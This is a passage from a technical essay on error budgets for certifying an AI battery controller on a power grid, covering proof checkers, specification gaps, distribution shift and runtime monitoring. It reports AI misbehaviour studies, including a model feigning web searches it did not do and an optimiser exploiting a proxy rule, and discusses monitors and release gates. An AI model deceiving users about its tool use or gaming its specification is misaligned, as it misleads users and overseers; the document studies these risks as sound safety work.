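Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check unless the verifier also writes the proof down. VNN-COMP doesn't require written proofs yet, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. With a written proof, the engineers only have to trust the checker, the compiler, the hardware and the encoding. A short checker is easier to review, but no formula converts its number of lines into a probability of error.

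A second, independently written checker helps to the extent that it rejects false proofs that the first one accepts. If engineers think there is a 0.002 probability that the first checker has accepted a false proof, the second must have a 90% chance of rejecting such a proof to lower the probability that both have accepted one to 0.0002. To estimate the second checker's chance of rejecting such a proof, the engineers could plant bugs in copies of the first checker, collect the false proofs those copies accept, and count how many the second checker rejects. They can't use the first checker's real mistakes for this, because they would fix any mistake they knew about.

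Two checkers that receive the same faulty encoding will both approve a proof of the wrong statement. In earlier competitions, each neural-network verifier had its own parser for the problem files, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The 2026 competition introduced a stricter file format with ready-made parsers. This should prevent many misreadings, but if every tool uses the same parser, a bug in it will give them all the same wrong problem. Their answers will then agree, so comparing them won't reveal the bug.

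To account for rounding errors, engineers can verify the code that will run in deployment. Szász and colleagues show that a common method of computing bounds is sound for a deployed network if the verifier uses the network's order of operations, precision and rounding. This only works if the deployment always uses the same order, which many graphics processors don't guarantee. When the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst one. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can find it in general, and they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem.

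Jia and Rinard suggest removing the differences instead. Suppose all the values entering a layer of the network are multiples of s, and all its weights are multiples of t. Every exact result is then a multiple of s × t. If the computer's error is always less than half of that spacing, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever the order of operations. The engineers can check this condition by proving a limit on the error. However, researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

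A safety margin is a simpler remedy, but it can give false reassurance. An engineer might verify a line limit of 100 megawatts and operate the line at 99.99, assuming that rounding errors are smaller than the difference. Jia and Rinard reject the equivalent shortcut for image classifiers because nobody has proved that the verifier's error stays within the margin.

### What would support 0.0002

Suppose the battery engineers use written proofs, two checkers and a controller whose arithmetic they have verified. They have no designed error to budget for, so the whole 0.0002 is available for undesigned error. They then search for bugs and find none that makes the certificate false. How much this should reduce their doubt depends on d, the probability that the search would have found such a bug if there was one.

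An engineer who starts with a credence of 0.02 in such a bug should, after a clean search, have a credence of

0.02 × (1 − d) / (0.98 + 0.02 × (1 − d))

This falls to 0.0002 if d is about 99%. To test whether the search is that good, the engineers could plant bugs in copies of the verifier and ask a separate team to find them. Finding all 299 of 299 planted bugs would support a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, provided the planted bugs were a random sample of the relevant kind.

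Whether that proviso holds is a matter of judgement. A team that had never heard of order-dependent rounding wouldn't plant a bug that exploits it, and might not find one either. Bugs that survive years of use are probably also harder to find than bugs a colleague invents in an afternoon. Planting bugs therefore tests the search, but it can't show that the search would find 99% of the real bugs.

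The starting credence of 0.02 is also a judgement, and it matters just as much. A colleague who starts at 0.1 and accepts the same detection rate ends up at about 0.0011, which exceeds the controller's entire budget.

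## Specification gaps in failure records and formalisation audits

In the inequality for the battery controller, the specification gap is D(H without B), the probability that the controller follows every written rule for the whole period and still causes a harmful outage. A better proof checker can't reduce this probability, because the controller has broken no rule.

Engineers would estimate the proportion of compliant periods that contain a harmful outage, then multiply it by the probability that a period is compliant to get the gap. Since that probability is at most 1, any upper limit on the proportion is also an upper limit on the gap.

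Either way, someone has to decide what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases. If a half-second dip in voltage resets the clocks in ten thousand kitchens, some people would call it harm and others a nuisance. The engineers might let a panel settle such cases in advance, but the figure they arrive at would then depend on the panel's judgement.

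### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications in the same way as world models and verifiers:

| Level | Specification | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The controller only minimises cost |
| 1 | Human judges assess safety by intuition | Dispatchers say whether a plan looks safe to them |
| 2 | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | "Cause no harmful outages", as a language model understands it |
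| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | No line carries more than its rated load |
| 4 | Formal logic with neural networks for some concepts | No hospital loses power, where a network identifies the hospitals |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI composed from parts that people audited | AI-written rules for each type of customer, checked by engineers |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A formal definition of harm from any loss of power |
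| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want | The same for every effect of the controller in every context |

The line limits and the five-minute rule are at level 3, where engineers have long experience. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian, for example, but engineers can formally require that a car doesn't hit one. As with verifiers, though, a higher level doesn't imply any particular probability of harm.

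Most formal rules are proxies for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose human dispatchers always tried to avoid interruptions of any length. The records would then include almost no afternoons with a dozen short interruptions, and nearly all recorded harm would come from long blackouts. A controller that minimises cost under the five-minute rule might get through an evening peak by cutting off a district for four minutes at a time, because that is the cheapest option.

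The same rules could therefore have a gap close to zero under human dispatchers and a large one under an optimising controller. As with the world model, the engineers have to test the rules on the controller's own plans.

### Flaws in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, sorted flaws in much the same way as the error budget does. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Each had a machine-checked proof of correctness. In more than eight months of testing and reading code, they found 16 bugs:

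| Location of the flaw | Bugs | Closest line of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between the verified code and its surroundings | 11 | World-model error |
| Specification | 2 | Specification gap |
| Verification tools | 3 | Verifier unsoundness |

The interface bugs came from false assumptions about the network, the disk or the available memory. Verdi's server, for instance, relied on a single read operation to deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived.

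One of the specification bugs was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet's code recognised duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't consider handling duplicates part of correctness, and they added a comment to the code saying so. The other bug was in a test program for Chapar, where a check repeated the condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

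Neither specification bug caused wrong results in the programs as written. They added nothing to the budget's D(H without B), because IronFleet's programmers had written the duplicate check anyway. The battery controller has no such protection. An optimising controller will tend to leave out a precaution that costs money if the specification doesn't require it.

The counts also depend on where one draws the boundary between interface bugs and the specification gap. The properties to be proved for Verdi and Chapar didn't include servers continuing to respond, so a crash violates none of them. Fonseca and colleagues list six of the 11 interface bugs as making servers crash or hang without returning incorrect results. The budget's definitions put this harm in the specification gap, which would raise that count from two to eight, half the total.

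They also suggest looking for such gaps with negative testing, which means damaging a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. Their tool makes random changes to a function that the developer selects. On three functions in IronFleet, it took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the duplicate check without failing verification. The battery engineers could similarly add a dozen one-minute interruptions to a certified plan and resubmit it. If the verifier accepts the altered plan, they have found a gap, but only because someone already suspected that short interruptions do harm.

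### Industrial incidents

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, has published a similar record for industrial control systems. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the incident analysis of its first edition from 1995, which HSE still considers valid despite later advances in technology. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents as percentages, from which the numbers of incidents follow:

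| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Even if the HSE record and the software study by Fonseca and colleagues were random samples, they would be too small to settle how to divide the 0.001. The specification would get 0.00044 under the HSE figures and 0.000125 under the software study's original count. The 95% confidence interval for the specification's share runs from about 27% to 62% in the HSE record and from about 2% to 38% in the software study.

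More data of this kind wouldn't help, because the records contain only failures. Suppose the 34 incidents happened during 34,000 years of combined operation across all the systems in use. Inadequate specification would then have caused an incident about once every 2,300 years. If the total were 34 million years, the rate would be a thousand times lower, but specification's share of incidents would still be 44%. The share can also rise without any change in specifications. If better maintenance had prevented the five incidents in operation and maintenance, specification would have caused 15 of 29 incidents, or 52%.

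The shares also don't show how much risk to permit. If specifications cause many failures, the engineers might give them a larger allowance because the errors are hard to avoid, or they might devote more resources to specifications and reduce the allowance.

The records also include only failures that someone noticed and explained. HSE says its case studies show how obvious defects could have been prevented, and defects that nobody understood would not serve that purpose. Specification gaps are especially easy to miss because they do not appear in a log of rule violations. FMLink nevertheless infers that about three-fifths of all control-system failures originate before operation begins.

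### Audits of formal statements

Some specification gaps come from mistakes in translating ordinary language into a formal language, and researchers have measured these mistakes directly. Most of this work concerns mathematics in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, translated the main results of 50 research papers into formal statements by hand over ten months, starting with the easiest. Specialists reviewed every translation. Language models then audited the files several times and found translation mistakes that the reviewers had missed for 11 papers (22%). For another seven papers, the models found that the published theorem was false without an unstated assumption,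 usually a trivial one. The team corrected the mistakes before releasing the dataset and knows of no others since, but the release was less than two months old at the time of writing.

Browning and colleagues also report that Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, mostly of open problems, has had 511 fixes for mistranslations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40% of the formal statements in *miniF2F*, a benchmark of competition problems.

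Error rates can be much lower for small, simple statements. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates individual steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) unfaithful. In 12 cases, the student had made a small error that prevented the translation from compiling, and the system corrected it despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. Such a repair would be dangerous in a safety specification, because the rule would compile and the engineers might not notice that its meaning had changed.

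Reviewers make mistakes too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests translations of 227 textbook statements and estimates that its two-stage review misses about one in six of the errors that people confirm. Most of the human reviewers also accepted at least three translations that Lean showed to be wrong. In *Sage* (2026), an automated check of meaning agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 71.1% of 45 translations. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so the check would probably disagree with annotators less often on ordinary ones.

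Many of the mistakes are easy to overlook. The taxonomy in *Formal Conjectures* (2026) includes missing brackets, omitted assumptions and misunderstandings of Lean's number types. For example, when Lean subtracts a natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. An engineer might write the rule "supply minus demand is never negative" using natural numbers. With a supply of 400 megawatts and a demand of 450, Lean would calculate 0, so the rule would hold despite the shortfall. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of AI-written code with formal proofs, sorts specification errors into 12 types, including conditions that are trivially true.

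Ordinary use tends to expose the harmless mistakes in a specification first. People usually notice when a rule is too strict, because the verifier rejects plans that everyone considers safe. A rule that is too permissive makes plans easier to verify and prompts no complaints.

These rates can't go straight into the budget, but they can be used to estimate how rarely a faulty specification must lead to harm for a share of 0.0002 to hold. Suppose the grid specification has 20 rules, with independent mistakes. At the 1.7% rate for correct student steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 29%. At the 22% rate for research theorems, it is over 99%. To meet the share, the engineers would have to show that a specification with a mistake leads to harm in fewer than about 7 in 10,000 periods in the first case and 2 in 10,000 in the second. The audits provide no evidence on this because they don't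 measure the harm that wrong statements cause.

They also cover only the translation from plain language to formal language. Even if an engineer translated the five-minute rule perfectly, the waterworks would still lose its pumps.

### Reviewing the controller's plans

The engineers could instead ask experts to review plans that satisfy the specification and flag any that would do harm. By the same formula as for the world model, the experts would have to find about 15 million plans in a row harmless to show with 95% confidence that the error is within a share of 0.0002 over 1,000 plans. At two minutes per plan, the review would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. If the 5% chance of a misleading result also has to fit within the share, the experts would have to review about 60 million plans, which would take two million hours.

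These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful plan. If they missed one in six, as the two-stage review in *Beyond Compilation* misses one in six mistranslations, they would have to review 18 million plans instead of 15 million, which would take 600,000 hours. If they never recognise a certain kind of harm, reviewing more plans won't help. For example, a panel of electrical engineers might approve every plan that stops the waterworks because none of them knows how its pumps restart.

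Some harm also builds up over several plans. If the controller makes one plan per hour, a dozen one-minute interruptions might be spread over four plans, three in each. A reviewer who sees the plans separately and in random order could reasonably pass all four. To catch the harm, reviewers would need to see all the plans for a period together, which makes each judgement harder without reducing the number of plans.

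A language model could screen the plans at much lower cost, and the audit by Browning and colleagues shows that models can find mistakes that specialists missed. Even if the model wrongly flagged one safe plan in 1,000, people would have to examine only 15,000 of the 15 million, which would take 500 hours. But the engineers would need to know what fraction of the harmful plans the model catches. They could test this by planting harmful plans, as they might plant bugs in a verifier, but they can only plant kinds of harm they have thought of.

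### Stricter rules

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest conservative specifications, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety. One example requires that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. That wouldn't suit a battery controller, whose purpose is to influence the grid, but the engineers could forbid every interruption, however short.

The budget concerns only harmful outages, and every outage is an interruption. If the formal rule covers every interruption to every customer, a harmful outage can't happen without violating the rule, so D(H without B) is zero. The engineers still have to trust the translation of the rule, but one simple rule is easier to check than twenty complicated ones.

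The difficulty moves to other parts of the budget. If even the best plans cause a one-second interruption in 1 period out of 100, the certified bound can't be lower than 0.01, which is fifty times its share. The world model also has to predict very short interruptions at every address, which a model that calculates power flows minute by minute can't do. When the verifier rejects every plan, a backup has to run the batteries, and any outages it causes also count.

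The engineers might compromise by permitting interruptions of less than a second. The gap is then zero only if no interruption that short, or series of them, can cause harm. They could test this on pumps, medical devices and other equipment. That is easier than looking for every possible kind of harm, but they would need a list of the equipment that matters.

### Several specifications at once

A second team could write its own specification, and the controller would have to satisfy both. For a given controller, the combined specification's gap can't be larger than either separate gap, because any harmful period that satisfies both specifications also satisfies each one. If one team can demonstrate that its gap is at most 0.0002, the combined gap is also at most 0.0002. Without such a demonstration, engineers can put a number on the combined gap only if they assume something about how the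 omissions are related, as with a second proof checker. Suppose each specification would permit harm in 1% of the periods. The combined figure is 0.01% if the omissions are independent, but it may still be 1% if both teams forgot the waterworks.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, prove a similar limit for language models that translate text into formal facts. A majority vote among repeated translations removes independent errors but not errors that the translations share. Suppose that on 1% of questions, a shared misunderstanding makes each translation give the same wrong answer 90% of the time, and that on the rest, each translation is right 90% of the time. By their bounds, the error rate with 30 votes is still almost exactly 1%. Requiring a plan to satisfy every specification is stricter than a majority vote, because failing any one of them is enough to reject the plan. But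 if all the specifications omit the same requirement, a plan that violates it can still pass.

Comparing several specifications is more useful for finding gaps than for calculating them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose using AI to generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the grid, a program could search for plans that one team's rules permit and the other's forbid. People would then judge only those plans, instead of reading millions on which both teams agree.

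### A distribution over specifications

The framework also allows a distribution over specifications, with each candidate weighted by how credible the engineers find it. Suppose they give a probability of 0.98 that the five-minute rule covers all harmful outages, and 0.02 that repeated short interruptions are harmful too. If the controller causes repeated short interruptions in 5% of periods, the second candidate adds 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the probability of harm, which is the entire budget. To keep this addition within 0.0002, the controller would have to limit such periods to 1%. The verifier can do this calculation for any set of candidates, and the result gives the engineers a reason to limit short interruptions without forbidding them.

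The result is a credence, and it assumes that one of the candidates is right. If the engineers think there is a 1% chance that every candidate omits some kind of harm, and they can't say how often the controller would cause that harm, the worst case adds 0.01 to the total. Learning from people's choices might improve the weights, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data on human preferences can't single out one underlying reward function, even with unlimited data. Several candidates could therefore fit every choice people have made so far and still differ on a plan that nobody has judged yet.

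## Change after deployment: field evidence and monitoring

Suppose the battery engineers have ten years of perfect records on the day of certification. In one future, the grid stays the same; in another, a bus company connects a depot a week later, and every cold evening then ends in an outage. The records are the same in both futures, so any bound calculated from them is also the same. To be true in both, the bound would have to allow an outage probability of 1.

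Collecting more records before certification can't show how the grid will change afterward. Every number in the deployment-shift line of the budget therefore depends on an assumption about the maximum size of the shift or the kind of shift. Engineers may have good reasons for that assumption, such as a list of approved grid connections, but they can't derive it from tests run before the grid changed.

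### Limiting the total variation distance

The simplest assumption is that the total variation distance between the grid at certification and the grid in use is at most ε. By the definition of that distance,

D(B) ≤ C(B) + ε

so the line's share of 0.0002 pays for an ε of 0.0002. This is a very small shift. If the evening peak is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts, raising its average by d megawatts moves the distribution by about 0.4 × d/10. The limit of 0.0002 is reached at 5 kilowatts, roughly the power of two electric kettles. Over a whole period of evenings, even less is enough.

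Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, build such an allowance into conformal prediction. To keep the failure probability at δ despite a shift of up to ε, they set the error margin as if only δ − ε were permitted. The minimum number of recorded runs is then

(1 − δ + ε) / (δ − ε)

For δ = 0.2, a finite margin requires at least 4 runs with no shift, 17 with ε = 0.142 and 999 with ε = 0.199. Once ε reaches δ, no finite margin is enough.

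Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay at least 60 feet above the ground. The noise in its height had a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. They used an allowance of 0.142 for this shift, so the margin had to cover about 94% of the calibration errors instead of 80%. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached its target of 80% coverage only with the allowance. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) reports the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues also tried two methods that were more conservative, and both reached 80% even without an allowance. Conservatism elsewhere in a calculation can compensate for some shift, but engineers can't know beforehand that it will be enough.

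A one-sixth increase in the noise thus needed an allowance 710 times the grid's share. Zhao and colleagues could also estimate the distance by sampling from both distributions, but the battery engineers can't sample from next year's grid.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, take a different approach. Their method gives more weight to records that probably resemble the new case, such as recent ones, and it runs without a value for ε. Shift then reduces the probability that the margin covers the new case. For independent data, the reduction is at most

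2 × sum over all records of (weight of the record × its total variation distance from the new case)

The weights, including one for the new case, add up to 1. The engineers still need to assume something about the distances to get a number. They also can't tell in advance whether the margin will be too narrow or too wide, since that depends on whether the outcomes become more or less variable.

Giving weight only to recent records conflicts with the need for many records. A margin that misses at most 0.0002 of periods needs at least 4,999 recorded periods. Suppose the grid's forecast errors drift steadily, by a distance of at most ε per period. With equal weights on the most recent 4,999 periods, the formula limits the loss to about 5,000 × ε. Keeping that loss within another 0.0002 requires ε to be at most 4 in 100 million, so the grid would have to be almost completely stable for centuries.

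### A gate that tightens with the allowance

A declared allowance can also decide which actions an AI may take. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proposes this for generative AI, with actions that range from a normal answer to a refusal. (The translation checker called *Sage* is a separate system.) The gate assumes that its probabilities are right except for a fraction ε, which could fall on the worst possible case. The risk of an action is then

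(1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm

Suppose a battery policy has an expected outage probability of 0.0002, an outage is certain in the worst case, and the risk ceiling is 0.0005. With an allowance of ε = 0.0002, the risk is about 0.0004 and the policy passes, but raising ε to 0.0004 brings the risk to about 0.0006 and the policy fails. Increasing the allowance can never make a rejected action acceptable. If no action passes, the gate selects the lawful action with the lowest risk and leaves the ceiling unchanged.

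The formula gives engineers a way to reduce shift's share of the error budget without predicting the shift. If they can show that a policy would cause an outage with a probability of at most 0.1 under any conditions, the same ε uses only a tenth as much of the budget. But people choose ε and write it into the release document, so entering a smaller number lets a policy pass the release check without making the grid more stable.

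### Limiting how far conditions move

Total variation distance treats a tiny change on every evening as a large shift. The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far conditions have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If the probability of an outage changes by at most L for each unit of movement, and the distance is at most ρ, then

risk after the shift ≤ risk before the shift + ρ × L

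For example, suppose each degree of temperature changes the outage probability by at most 0.0001. If temperatures move by no more than two degrees on average, the shift adds at most 0.0002. If every evening instead becomes 0.1 degrees warmer, and temperatures have a standard deviation of five degrees, the total variation distance is about 0.008, forty times the 0.0002 share, while the Wasserstein formula adds only 0.00001.

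L is hard to justify. A line can go from safe to failed as its load crosses the limit, which makes the slope infinite. Engineers can replace the sudden failure with a score that rises from 0 to 1 over the last 5 megawatts below the limit. The slope is then 0.2 per megawatt, so a share of 0.0002 permits an average movement of only one kilowatt.

*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) proposes calculating L from how quickly the AI's output changes with its input and how quickly the loss changes with that output. Existing verifiers can bound the first rate. The theorem assumes that only the inputs shift, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

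This isn't enough as stated, because the proof compares the expected loss at two inputs but uses the first input's outcomes for both. If a controller ignores temperature, its output has a slope of zero, and the theorem implies that no change in temperature can raise the risk. But if all the electric heaters in a district switch on below five degrees and overload a line, a drop from 5.1 to 4.9 degrees raises the risk from 0 to 1, even though the relation between temperature and outages hasn't changed. The bound needs the further assumption that outcomes also change gradually with the input, and for the grid this has to come from the world model.

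Gokavarapu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. A predictor always answers 0, which is always correct at first. The inputs then move by an arbitrarily small distance, while the correct answer becomes 1 everywhere, so the risk rises from 0 to 1. This can happen even if the inputs don't move at all. Similarly, a small measured shift in the weather doesn't show how much the risk has changed if households have replaced their gas boilers with heat pumps.

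### Shifts that engineers can correct

How engineers can repair a demand forecast depends on what changed. If cold evenings become more common but demand on a cold evening stays the same, engineers can give past cold evenings more weight. If heat pumps change the demand at a given temperature, engineers can't use the temperature records to correct the forecast.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how a change in the mix of requests affects AI systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one of its datasets, CLINC, out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. When the researchers raised the proportion to 30%, the precision of an outdated policy fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

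Changes in the correct answers did more damage. With a shift of 5%, recalibrating on new labelled data restored precision to 0.913 only by roughly halving the share of requests answered. At 10%, the recalibrated system answered no requests. The equivalent for the battery controller is a verifier that rejects every plan.

### Predicted and actual misbehaviour at OpenAI

Field data can show how large deployment shifts have been. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares predicted with actual rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations with one model, cut them off after a user's message and had the next, unreleased model write the reply. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the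 release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the production results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

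For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but it did better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. It would therefore be more useful to an engineer who only needs to know which risks are rising than to one who needs a number for an error budget.

Williams and colleagues also separated the sources of error, much as the grid budget separates world-model error from deployment shift. They first had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own production conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour, to isolate errors in the simulation. They then compared its simulated replies in the older conversations with its simulated replies in the newer ones, to isolate the change in what users and earlier replies had put into the conversation. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation.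 Without simulation errors, the worst prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

If the battery controller's violation probability were 0.0002 at certification, an increase by a factor of 2.5 would add 0.0003 in deployment, which is more than the budget set aside for deployment shift. A factor of 21 would add 0.004, four times the total budget. These factors describe chat models over a few months and can't be transferred to a grid, but they show why it isn't safe to assume by default that the environment is stable.

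Changes within one deployment were often as important as a new release. Across the 20 categories, the median variation during a deployment was greater than the median change between neighbouring deployments, although the opposite was true for the most variable categories. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during this time, so the comparison doesn't isolate changes in users, but it does suggest that keeping the same model isn't enough to keep the rate of harm constant.

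Older data also made the predictions worse, but less than one might expect. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data. The two sources also have different users, so age accounts for only part of the gap.

None of this evidence covers failures as rare as the grid budget requires. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000 conversations, 150 times the 2 in 10 million allowed per plan. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it would appear is about 10%. The main results also exclude business and programming traffic, and conversations with attached files.

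AI agents are harder to simulate because their actions change files and other systems. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent, Codex, and had a language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, another model picked its imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. Simulated GPT-5.4 agents also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. These results support the simulator, but they don't measure how misbehavior rates change when agents gain new abilities, and the researchers warn against using them as evidence about that change.

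In 2026, developers also disclosed that they had wrongly believed some evaluations were isolated from real systems. This kind of error belongs in the world-model share of the error budget because the assumption was already false when the evaluation began.

### What monitoring changes

If engineers can't prevent a shift, they can limit how long the controller operates after one. A monitor compares incoming data with the model and hands the batteries to a backup when they no longer agree. The shift line then becomes

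chance of a shift × (chance of missing it + average plans before detection × harm rate per plan)

This treats a missed shift as certain harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a shift in the period, the monitor misses one shift in 1,000, and it takes 50 plans to detect the others. If the harm rate after the shift is 2 in 100,000 per plan, the line is

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 50 × 0.00002 = 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002

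Without a monitor, the same caution would put the line at 0.1. The improvement is large, but it depends on four inputs that don't have equally good support:

| Input | Value | What engineers can measure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shift | 10% | How often known kinds of change happened in the past |
| Missed shifts | 1 in 1,000 | How many simulated shifts of known kinds the monitor misses |
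| Plans before detection | 50 | The delay for those simulated shifts, and the time the backup needs to take over |
| Harm rate after the shift | 2 in 100,000 per plan | Nothing, if the shift is of an unknown kind |

A share of 0.0002 allows a harm rate of 2 in 10 million per plan, and the rate in the example is already a hundred times that. An unknown shift could be much worse. If the harm rate were 2 in 1,000 per plan, the line would rise to about 0.01, ten times the whole budget, even if the monitor worked as before.

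The formula also leaves out harm after the alarm. If there is a 10% chance that the backup is needed, and a 1% chance that it then causes an outage during the rest of the period, this adds 0.001 to the risk, which again is the entire budget. Monitoring can meet the target only if the backup remains very safe under the new conditions.

### How quickly a monitor can react

The monitor has to track something more frequent than outages, since 50 plans at an outage rate of 2 in 100,000 would produce one only 0.1% of the time. Suppose demand normally exceeds a warning level on 1% of plans, and a shift raises this to 10%. The monitor can keep a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 10 after each exceedance and by 0.909 after every other plan. Without a shift, the score doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. This bound holds however often engineers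 check the score, provided the chance of an exceedance on the next plan is never above 1%, whatever happened on earlier plans.

The score reaches 1,000 after about 50 plans if the shift is there from the start. If the shift comes later, the score has already fallen and takes longer to reach 1,000. The monitor can avoid this by starting a new score at every plan, each with a thousandth of the initial value. The limit on false alarms still applies to the sum of the scores, but detection takes about 100 plans, which doubles the second term of the calculation to 0.0002.

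Small shifts take much longer to detect. If exceedances rise only from 1% to 2%, a score designed for that change needs about 1,800 plans, or almost two periods. A change that barely affects demand, such as the new clinic with its dialysis machines, may never raise an alarm.

Published monitors usually guarantee a limit on false alarms, but not on missed shifts. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether a safety certificate trained in simulation still fits a system's observed motion. Its monitor limits false alarms no matter when monitoring stops, and can be set to be more cautious or more responsive early in a run. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise controls false alarms and also aims for faster detection. A false-alarm rate of 0.001 therefore doesn't justify entering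 0.001 in the error budget as the chance of missing a shift.

Measured detection rates vary widely with the size of the shift. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a detection rate of 31% when the miss rate was 0.02 above its permitted level and 99.6% when it was 0.04 above. Even the smaller excess is a hundred times the grid's share of 0.0002. In *Available Guardrails*, a monitor detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

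Engineers can react faster to conditions they have listed in advance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a monitor that triggers a fallback when conditions, such as extreme weather, leave the certified range. The battery controller could stop as soon as the forecast temperature falls below that range, before it carries out any plan. The utility could also require notice of every large new connection and suspend the certificate before the bus depot opens. These rules need no statistics, but they cover only the changes that someone thought to list.

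### When a certificate should expire

The monitoring calculation also limits how long a certificate can last. A shift that the monitor misses in the first period is still present in the second. If each period adds a 0.0001 chance of a missed shift, the shift line in period k is

k × 0.0001 + 0.0001

This is 0.0002 in the first period and 0.0003 in the second. It reaches 0.001 by the ninth period, which is about a year after certification if the controller makes one plan per hour. With these inputs, a yearly renewal would be too late. The engineers would have to renew the certificate after every period or build a monitor that misses only one shift in 9,000.

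Renewal resets the count only if the new tests would find what the monitor missed. The engineers need different evidence, such as site inspections or a survey of new equipment, because running the same monitor on the same demand data again wouldn't help.

Some events should end a certificate before its expiry date. In *SAGE*, a signed release document specifies the exact model, prompt, tools, routing and expiry date. Any material change revokes the approval, and the system stays offline until people re-evaluate it and sign a new document. The system can restrict itself or return to an earlier approved version, but it can't approve itself or change its own thresholds. Eslamimehr used a small formal model to check that expiry always leads to deactivation. The check concerns the procedure, so it doesn't help anyone choose the expiry date.

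Bensalem and colleagues also want developers to re-estimate each layer's failure probability after the underlying language model is updated and after sustained drift. For small departures from the certified conditions, they propose guarantees that weaken in proportion to the departure instead of failing at once. This would suit a battery controller whose forecast is slightly off, if the engineers could prove how much each departure adds to the risk. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has an adequate measure of how far a language-model agent's behaviour has departed from what the certificate assumed.

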